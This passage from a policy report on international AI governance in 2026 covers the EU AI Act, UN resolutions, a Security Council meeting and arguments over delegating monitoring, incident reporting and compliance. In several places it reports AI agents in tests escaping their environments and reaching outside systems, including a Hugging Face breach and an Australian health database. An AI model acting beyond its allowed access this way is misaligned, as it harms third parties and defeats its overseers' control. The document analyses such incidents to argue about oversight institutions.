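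The Convention lets each government either apply its principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". A government does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's internal evaluation might have qualified for the research exemption at first, but the exemption would have been harder to claim once agents reached other people's data.

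None of this is in force yet. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Convention had 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU's does not count toward those three because it is not a member state. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the Convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, and the first reports might not be due until spring 2029. China has not signed, and could join only after the Convention takes effect and only if every party agreed to invite it.

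### The EU's power to fine

When the EU ratified the Convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to restrict access to general-purpose models and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for failing to report an incident under Article 73. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

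The United States and China cannot veto these decisions, but a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost the company more than a fine. According to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), members of the public can complain to the AI Office, and people who work with AI providers can report violations confidentially.

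The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December 2026. The AI Office began in August with a "simple request for information", which Mätzler thought was less simple than its title suggested. In October, Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had already urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively after the Hugging Face breach.

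Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not use its power, since large EU competition cases often take years. But fining an American developer could provoke political retaliation. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation.

National enforcement in the EU is also behind schedule. 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact for supervising AI on their markets, which they were due to do by August 2025. The delay matters more for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, which national authorities mostly supervise, than for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises itself. An AI treaty that left enforcement to nearly 200 governments would probably face much longer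 delays.

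## What governments have agreed to and refused since 2023

The EU is still the only group of states whose common institutions can demand an AI incident report, inspect a developer and fine it. Elsewhere, governments have agreed to scientific assessment, regular meetings and, in the case of the United States and China, a channel for warnings. The United States has openly refused any new global structure for governing AI. In most other forums, governments have rarely faced a text on incident reporting or compliance that any of them would have had to refuse.

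At the AI summit at Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They commissioned the International AI Safety Report but gave no organisation any authority over developers. At the Seoul summit six months later, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding statement.

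### The Global Digital Compact

The UN Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. Three days later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. It included two of the Advisory Body's recommendations, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue (paragraph 56, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*). Governments also agreed to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems, but they did not adopt the Advisory Body's suggestion that states voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.

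The Compact's negotiators had softened its language on AI a few months earlier. The first draft aimed to "govern emerging technologies, including AI, for humanity". Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* recorded that in May 2024 this became to "enhance international governance" of them. The change is small, but governments can enhance governance just by improving what they already do.

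### How resolution 79/325 changed in negotiation

The Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue to a later resolution. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and published a first draft in March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025, and United Nations records show that no country asked for a vote.

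The clearest weakening of monitoring came early, between the first draft and June. Under the first draft, the Scientific Panel would assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI and identify "model biases", producing outputs quickly enough to keep up with the technology. ICC (2025), a business organisation, quoted this wording in its comments. By June, capabilities and biases had been removed, and the Panel's task was to synthesise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel can still discuss what models can do, as it did in its brief on the Hugging Face breach, but it has no instruction to track capabilities.

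The negotiators also changed how the Panel's members would be chosen. Under a May draft, a 20-person committee would have appointed them, with governments nominating ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General appointing the other ten (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*). In the adopted version, the Secretary-General recommends a list of people and the Assembly appoints them. The United States later objected to how the UN had selected the members, and in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against them. Appointment by the committee might have met part of that objection.

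Paragraph 8, which covers the intended outcome of the talks, changed the most between drafts. The Assembly will review the Compact at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, and each draft set out a different contribution to that review on AI governance.

| Version | Planned result |
|---|---|
| Second revision, June 2025 | A "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the review |
| Third revision, June 2025 | A separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, adopted before the review |
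| Fourth revision, July 2025 | A declaration that governments would negotiate and others could endorse |
| Adopted text, August 2025 | "Common understandings" on priorities, agreed through consultations |

The third revision, published by the United Nations in June, was the most ambitious. A General Assembly resolution could have told a UN office to collect voluntary incident reports from governments. A declaration probably could not have done this, and common understandings certainly cannot. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, no longer included the planned resolution.

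Some provisions became stronger. In the second revision, the United Nations only encouraged candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the later versions require it. The Panel's updates to the Assembly increased from one a year to as many as two. But the exclusion of military AI also became firmer. The second revision mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact, while the final text limits all work of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain, so accidents with military systems are outside the scope of both.

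Neither the June and July drafts nor the adopted resolution mentions AI incidents, monitoring of AI systems or compliance checks, so no government had to strike out such a clause that summer. The closest the United Nations came was to list accountability and human oversight among seven subjects for the Dialogue to discuss. The drafts do not show which governments asked for which changes, so it is unclear from them whether the United States, China or anyone else kept the stronger functions out.

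The resolution also gave the two new bodies little money or time. The UN Secretariat has to support them "within existing resources", with voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. The Advisory Body had wanted the Dialogue to meet twice a year, but the Assembly agreed to only one meeting a year, of up to two days. The Assembly can decide at the 2027 review whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms.

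### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short version from the UN's digital technology office, sets out:

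- AI can help development, if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

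The areas of agreement do not include incident reporting, monitoring or compliance. On oversight, the fourth point offers the UN as a "convening platform", meaning a place for governments to meet, not an authority that supervises anyone. The omissions may partly reflect timing, since the delegates met before Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. But the co-chairs finished their summary nearly two weeks after OpenAI and METR published their investigations, and the areas of agreement still did not include incidents.

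The list reflects what most UN members want. A government with no frontier developer and few data centres has more to gain from training and computing power than from a system for reporting escapes from American test environments, though that may change if an AI agent breaks into one of its own databases. According to the Center on International Cooperation, opening a forum to everyone makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

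The second Dialogue, whose co-chairs are supposed to produce the common understandings, will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. A government that wanted to raise the Hugging Face breach there would therefore have had to wait almost ten months.

### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 under the British presidency and its second in December 2024 under the American one (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025)). South Korea convened another in September 2025, where Bengio told the Council that agreements on AI would need new verification technology, as nuclear agreements had, because "countries may not trust each other" (UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)).

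France organised the meeting of 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France justified bringing the subject to the Council by arguing that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, the Center on International Cooperation reported. Four experts and executives gave briefings, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised:

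- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements that promote AI designed to be safe from the start. He also called for governments to license frontier AI.
- Altman proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other.
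- Amodei suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.
- Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, asked for stronger standards on disclosure, including a duty to share the full traces of AI agents (the records of what they did, step by step).

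All four wanted governments to learn more about incidents, and sooner. A common definition would address the mismatch between European and American reporting laws. Amodei went furthest on compliance, asking for a way to verify that states had kept their promises. But in Xinhua's account, none of the four named an organisation to receive the reports or said what would happen to a company or government that withheld them.

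Delangue's proposal would burden the companies the most. Hugging Face would have learned much more from a full trace than it did from OpenAI's first statement. Stanciuc reported that the victim's own timeline covers about 17,600 actions over five days. Attackers could also learn from a published trace which weaknesses the agents had found. It would be safer to give full traces to victims and investigators first and publish them only after the flaws had been repaired.

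The executives' appeals were awkward because their companies already hold most of the information they want governments to share. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). That is a reason for governments to set the rules, but OpenAI could report its incidents in a standard form without being required to. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Bengio said, similarly rejecting the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down.

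Amodei could cite some voluntary disclosure by Anthropic, which had reported four cases that summer in which its Claude models reached outside companies' real systems during tests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. The narrow agreement he proposed is appealing because nearly every government has already renounced biological weapons. But unless states also accepted the verification he asked for, it would share the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

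### The American and Chinese positions

The United States rejected the idea of a new institution at the same meeting. Kratsios said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). He also warned against a "drift toward global governance", a warning he later repeated in writing. The day before, Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. Kratsios offered allies a share in the benefits of American AI, which would not in itself give them a say in its rules.

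Despite this broad refusal, the Trump administration agreed in the same week to set up the incident channel with China. It was apparently willing to exchange warnings with another government as long as no institution gained authority over American companies. Washington might therefore accept an international reporting system that worked like a hotline, but this administration would almost certainly reject an inspectorate.

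China's position sounds like the opposite. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that countries should soon agree on a global framework. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that Fu also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's risks, and for humans to keep the final decision on military uses. On 31 July, Fu had promised that China would work through the UN on the major questions of AI governance (China Daily, 2026).

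Fu spent much of the September speech defending each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers, attacking exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and saying AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. These are complaints about American technology policy as much as proposals for safety. The request for emergency response and cross-border cooperation comes closest to incident reporting. Xinhua's account includes no duty to report, no inspections and no offer to open Chinese developers to outsiders.

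Fu raised the subject again at a Council debate on 24 November, calling on all states to strengthen cooperation so that new technologies benefit humanity (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). China risks little by voicing such support for the UN while the United States is certain to block anything stronger. China's willingness to accept real obligations will remain untested until another government asks it to accept a specific one, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents at Chinese companies.

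### Rival and partial offers

In May 2026, OpenAI supported an international body for AI that the United States would lead and China would join. It would include the two governments that matter most, which many proposals fail to do. But American leadership would make it hard for China to trust the body's findings about Chinese companies, and the American government does not seem to want to lead it. By September, according to the reported version of his speech, Altman was asking the Council for standards, reporting systems and secure channels without saying who should run them.

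China proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization** in 2025, with the stated aims of cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries and coordination of rules. It is now established in Shanghai. Fu called it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. Fu described it to the Council as an open platform and, as far as Xinhua reported, did not mention collecting incident reports or checking what members do.

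It could take on such work later because, unlike most other proposals, it already has a headquarters and member states. Its usefulness would then depend on whether China let it examine Chinese models. The United States is unlikely to join an organisation that China founded and hosts, so most frontier developers would remain outside it.

The G7 governments have held talks on sharing information about AI incidents. They already have a common questionnaire for developers, which the OECD manages, and they trust each other more than the Security Council's members do. The US government might also accept an agreement among them because China is not a member. But without China, the agreement could not prevent the most dangerous kind of misunderstanding, in which the United States or China mistakes the other's accident for an attack. Australia is not a member either, so the G7 would have had to extend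 the scheme before anyone could have used it to send a warning about the health database.

In September, the White House reached an agreement with the heads of AI companies. Such an agreement can give one government better information, but it does not require that government to share it with others, and it gives foreign victims no right to request it.

In Barbados in November, Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight by 2027. This would go beyond resolution 79/325, because independent oversight implies that someone other than the company or its government judges what happened. Guterres cannot create the framework himself, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. At the 2027 review, his successor would have to persuade the General Assembly to add independent oversight, which it did not include in 2025.

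Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to the group's discussions and seek a single set of global standards, Borenstein and Peltz reported. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

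The list comes closer to the three functions than any other offer from a government since 2023. The G20 is a promising place for it because the United States, China and the EU are all members, and the group has already created one monitoring body without a treaty, the Financial Stability Board. However, the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff. Britain has not announced who would receive the disclosures or carry out the checks. If American policy does not change, Britain may have to choose between a compact that the United States will sign and one with meaningful independent checks.

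### Who has been given what

In the table, "assigned" means a body has the task under an adopted text, and "voluntary" means participants decide whether to take part. "Not mentioned" means the task does not appear in the texts and statements described above.

| Forum | Monitoring | Incident reporting | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assigned | Assigned | Assigned |
| AI summits | Voluntary, through the Safety Report | Not mentioned | Voluntary promises by companies |
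| UN General Assembly and Global Dialogue | Assigned to the Scientific Panel, using existing research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; accountability is a subject for discussion |
| UN Security Council | Proposed by Altman and Amodei | Proposed by all four briefers | Proposed by Amodei; the United States refused any new governance structure |
| US–China channel | Not mentioned | Voluntary, with details still unannounced | Not mentioned |
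| G7 | Voluntary company reports | Proposed | Not mentioned |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Guterres's framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proposed, as independent oversight |
| G20, through the Manchester Compact | Proposed, as disclosure of risks | Proposed | Proposed, as independent checks |

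## Why states withhold these powers

Outside the EU, governments have let international bodies study AI but not judge whether anyone has broken a rule. They often divide power this way in other fields too. Political scientists call the grant of such powers delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines it as two or more states giving an international body authority to make decisions or take actions. This includes authority to give non-binding advice, so the UN's Scientific Panel qualifies. A G7 summit barely qualifies, because the leaders give the group no authority in advance.

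### What states gain and lose by delegating

*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the two properties that make such organisations useful. Centralisation saves effort because one office can collect incident reports far more easily than the UN's 193 members can exchange them across 18,528 pairs. Independence makes findings believable. Few governments would accept an American claim that China had hidden an AI accident, but more would accept it from neutral staff.

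Independence also gives states a reason not to delegate, because staff who can find against a state's rival can find against that state too. Political scientists call the resulting loss of freedom to decide alone a sovereignty cost.

How much freedom a state gives up depends on the task it delegates. Green and Colgan's *Protecting Sovereignty, Protecting the Planet* (2013) studied a century of international environmental law and found that states tend to delegate monitoring and implementation, but rarely rule making or enforcement. The loss of freedom also depends on how a body gets its information. Raustiala's *Information and International Agreements* (2010) notes that some institutions monitor states intrusively while others rely on self-reporting, which is often unreliable. A panel that reads published AI research takes almost no freedom from governments. A duty to report incidents takes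 away some of their control over when bad news comes out, and a compliance body can publicly declare that a government broke its commitments.

States have also accepted monitoring before inspection under the treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its organisation still runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's tests, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. Even then, member governments would decide whether an explosion had broken the treaty.

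Some evidence suggests that states are willing to delegate judgment. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, and that the most common function is settling disputes, which is a form of judgment. This may be compatible with states' reluctance to delegate monitoring and compliance. A tribunal usually waits for one state to bring a case against another, often with the consent of both, whereas an inspectorate can start an investigation itself. Governments may object mainly to being judged at a time and on a subject they did not choose.

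Guzman (2003) asked why states leave out monitoring and dispute settlement when these would make their promises more credible. Part of the answer is that a violator's losses rarely go to the victim. In an ordinary lawsuit, one side's payment is the other's compensation, but a state that loses its reputation does not hand it to anyone. Suppose two countries are considering whether to add inspections to an AI agreement:

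| | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 30% | 20% |
| Average penalty for a violation | $10 million | $50 million |
| Expected penalty | $3 million | $10 million |

If a violation does $40 million of harm, inspections prevent an expected $4 million of it but add $7 million in expected penalties, so the two countries are better off without inspections. If the harm is $1 billion, inspections prevent an expected $100 million and are clearly worthwhile. A government that refuses inspections may therefore be acting sensibly given a low estimate of the danger, and could accept them if that estimate rose.

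### Sovereignty

If an international inspector could enter an American data centre and report that US law was inadequate, officials Americans did not elect would influence a decision that Congress now makes alone. A government may have good reasons, such as protecting a constitutional right, for a policy that a technical agency would call a violation. The government could leave the treaty, but other governments would then suspect it of hiding something.

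States accept such limits in many treaties because they gain influence over other states' conduct in return. AI also crosses borders with or without a treaty. Australia had no say in how OpenAI secured the agent that entered the country's health database, so an international rule might have given Australia more control over its own affairs. The sovereignty argument is much stronger for the United States and China, which would give up more control than they gained unless they came to fear each other's accidents.

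### Secrecy

Governments don't want to reveal their military uses of AI, the weaknesses their tests uncover or their companies' trade secrets. A shared test result could show an enemy which model was best at attacking a power grid. Leaks are a realistic fear. Hatz cites Toby Ord's research on how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. An agency with staff from dozens of countries would probably be easier to infiltrate.

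The United States has withheld even its own framework for examining AI models from the public. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. In early August, officials reviewed the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but would not publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. According to The Next Web, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for deciding which models to examine were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but an official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

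Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for documents on the government's AI testing framework. The government then refused to release key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages that officials had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The pages included the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

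The government cited national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could build a model just below it, and a list of trusted partners could help hackers choose targets. The case for hiding the general rules is weaker. The national security exemption covers only classified records, so it is hard to see how it could apply if, as reported earlier, the framework was not classified.

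Foreign governments know little more than the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration had also told its testing centre to stop publishing reviews of AI models while it carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An international body that relied on those reviews would have lost them.

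But the government did show the framework to companies it trusted, so secrecy need not rule out confidential sharing. Lack of trust is a harder problem than secrecy. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technologies required more trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold model weights and test details, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that an agent has escaped and is attacking a foreign hospital.

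### No agreed rule

Inspectors need rules to check compliance against, and governments have not agreed on any. Even the American framework, which one government wrote for itself, has no clear definition of the "state-of-the-art" models it covers, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Governments also disagree about which risks matter. A government worried about rogue agents would tell inspectors to look for different things than one worried about biased welfare software. If a compliance body began work before governments agreed on the risks and rules, its staff would in effect write the rules themselves.

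This is a sound objection to creating a compliance body now, but monitoring and reporting can come before a rule, as they did in the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1985, governments signed a convention that committed them to share research and observations but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits in 1987, and a procedure for dealing with violations was in place by 1992.

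Disagreement can be a reason to delegate, because states that distrust each other have more use for a neutral third party. Green and Colgan found that states were more likely to delegate when their preferences differed, and Koremenos found that more varied parties were more likely to give authority to an outside body. However, both studies looked at agreements that governments had reached, so they do not show that disagreement makes agreements easier to reach.

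### Concentration

The burden of overseeing frontier AI would fall mainly on the United States and China. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, according to UN figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). More than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub. In a body with one vote per country, they could impose rules that would place almost no burden on them. They would also struggle to supply inspectors, because most of the experts work for the companies or governments under inspection.

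Powerful states can avoid this by choosing informal arrangements. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) argues that states do so when they need speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) argues that informal bodies let officials in powerful states keep their autonomy and help politicians get around opponents at home. Both explanations fit the US–China incident channel, which leaves the word "incident" undefined.

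Weighted voting might reassure the host countries. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16 per cent of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need 85 per cent. A similar rule might persuade the United States to join an AI agency, but would also let it block findings against itself. The shortage of experts is easier to fix, because an agency can hire and train its own staff, as the IAEA does.

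### Speed

Formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the treaty took effect in 1997. If the compute used for frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, so negotiators could finish a treaty about models that were no longer in use.

Treaties are also hard to update, because each party can often veto changes. Meyer (2008) argues in *Soft Law As Delegation* that non-binding rules avoid this problem, because a state with a strong interest in a subject can try something new without anyone's permission. But the most powerful states then shape the rules, and the others lose the equality that a veto gives them.

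But treaties are not always slow. Governments adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. They could move quickly partly because they had the IAEA's 1985 voluntary guidelines on the subject to work from. An AI treaty could also build on existing drafts, and it could put compute thresholds in an annex that experts can revise. The slowness of treaties is therefore a reason to start drafting early.

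### Cost and overlap

By November 2025, there were 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide, according to Camelli and de Mooij. A new agency might repeat their work and compete with them for money and experts. Governments can also use informal bodies, which generally cost less to create, run, change and leave than treaty-based ones, as Abbott and Faude explain in *Low-Cost Institutions*.

Cost is a weak reason to withhold these powers, at least for rich countries. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example of a large training run would cost about $725 million at $25,000 each, several times what the IAEA spends on safeguards in a year.

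Existing AI governance initiatives overlap, but unevenly. In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body compared seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. Many sets of principles exist, but very few bodies have verification powers, so an agency limited to verification would duplicate little.

### The case for granting them anyway

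Rivals may need independent checks more than friends do. Suppose the United States and China each rate the possible outcomes of a risky kind of training as follows:

| | The other side holds back | The other side goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average, and going ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one half. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will abandon it if it thinks the other will probably cheat. Inspections that raised each side's estimate of p from 40 to 60 per cent would lead both to hold back, even without penalties.

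Suppose instead that going ahead alone is worth 4, because the winner gains a decisive advantage. Going ahead is then worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from holding back, so each government does better by going ahead even if it is confident that the other will hold back. Research reviewed in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) distinguishes these two cases. Information can solve the problem when states are only uncertain about each other, but when each gains by cheating alone, they need institutions that detect cheating and help to punish it. It is unclear which case describes AI, and the two governments may disagree about it.

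The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks under a 1987 missile treaty. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But these inspectors worked for their own governments. The need for reassurance is therefore a better argument for verification than for an international agency, although other countries would learn little from a system that only the two rivals ran.

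Supporters of stronger powers also warn against waiting for a disaster. Chernobyl and SARS led to better rules, but governments were still able to respond after both. They might not be able to if they lost control of a very capable AI system. Sceptics can fairly reply that rules written before an accident may target the wrong danger.

A crisis may also leave little time to negotiate. Hatz describes research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to seriously consider proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive. None succeeded. Governments could prepare for a similar moment by drafting an AI treaty and training inspectors now, and decide later whether to use them.

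### The case against central powers

Some critics object to the powers themselves, even if every state would grant them, partly because they could be abused. Whoever controlled a body that could stop training runs or block releases would have great power over companies and their customers. The American government may have given an early example in June 2026, when it imposed what the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Access did not return until 1 July. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that testing models under unpublished rules violates the rule of law. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objected that officials were choosing which companies could release products without congressional oversight. An international agency could affect more people, none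 of whom could vote out its leaders.

Large companies might also capture the regulator. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies had read the American rules. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry feared that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. An international agency would need technical staff from the leading developers, and some of those staff might hope to return to their old employers. The leading developers could also support requirements that smaller rivals could not afford.

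The last objection is that oversight could slow innovation. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releasing and exporting models could do this and help Chinese competitors. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, told a summit in June that companies rather than governments had built the technological frontier, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Delays can reduce profits, and they can also lead to deaths if they hold back a medical discovery, although it is impossible to identify the patients it would have saved.

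A single global regulator's mistakes would also affect every country. In the early 1960s, the US drug regulator refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, while dozens of other countries allowed it. If one world agency had made the decision, it might have allowed the drug in the United States too.

These arguments are strong against giving an agency the power to license models but much weaker against incident reporting, because a body that only collected reports could leak them but could not ban anything. Published rules, a right of appeal and powers that expire unless members renew them would reduce the risk of abuse. Keeping the powers at national level would not remove that risk, since the American examples all involve a national government. An international body that audited regulators could expose a government that treated companies arbitrarily.

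### One agency or several

Governments could reduce these risks by dividing the work among several bodies, which might also make each body more effective. In *Delegation and pooling*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish delegation, which gives authority to an organisation's own staff, from pooling, in which states give up their vetoes and decide together. They compared many organisations and found that those covering more subjects delegated more but pooled less. An agency for all of AI might therefore have influential staff but member governments that insisted on vetoes. States might accept majority voting more readily in a body with one narrow task, such as the OPCW, whose members outvoted Russia in 2018.

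Existing bodies and networks could take on much of the work:

| Task | Who could do it | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | UN Scientific Panel | Companies' unpublished results |
| Collecting incident reports | OECD | A duty on anyone to report |
| Urgent warnings | A network of national contact points | Information that companies have not given their own governments |
| Testing models | Network of national institutes | The right to test a model without its developer's consent |
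| Compliance | No existing body | A rule to check and the authority to judge |

In the hypothetical power cut, the OECD might receive a report from country B while a testing institute elsewhere found the same fault in the same agent. If the institute had promised the developer confidentiality, perhaps nobody would connect the two. Each of the forty other countries using the agent could assume that someone else would send a warning. A single agency could still miss the connection, but it would clearly be responsible for making it.

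Better coordination would close some of these gaps. Camelli and de Mooij suggest that governments map the existing bodies and compare three ways to coordinate them: a council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, or an observatory. The chosen coordinator could give each incident a common reference number and decide who must warn the other countries, but it could not pass on information that none of the bodies had a right to obtain.

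Compliance is the hardest task to separate from the others, because whoever judges a violation needs evidence that the other bodies hold. Governments could let a future compliance body see that evidence, but companies might then report less candidly. One compromise would be to keep near-miss reports confidential and give the compliance body access only to reports of actual harm.
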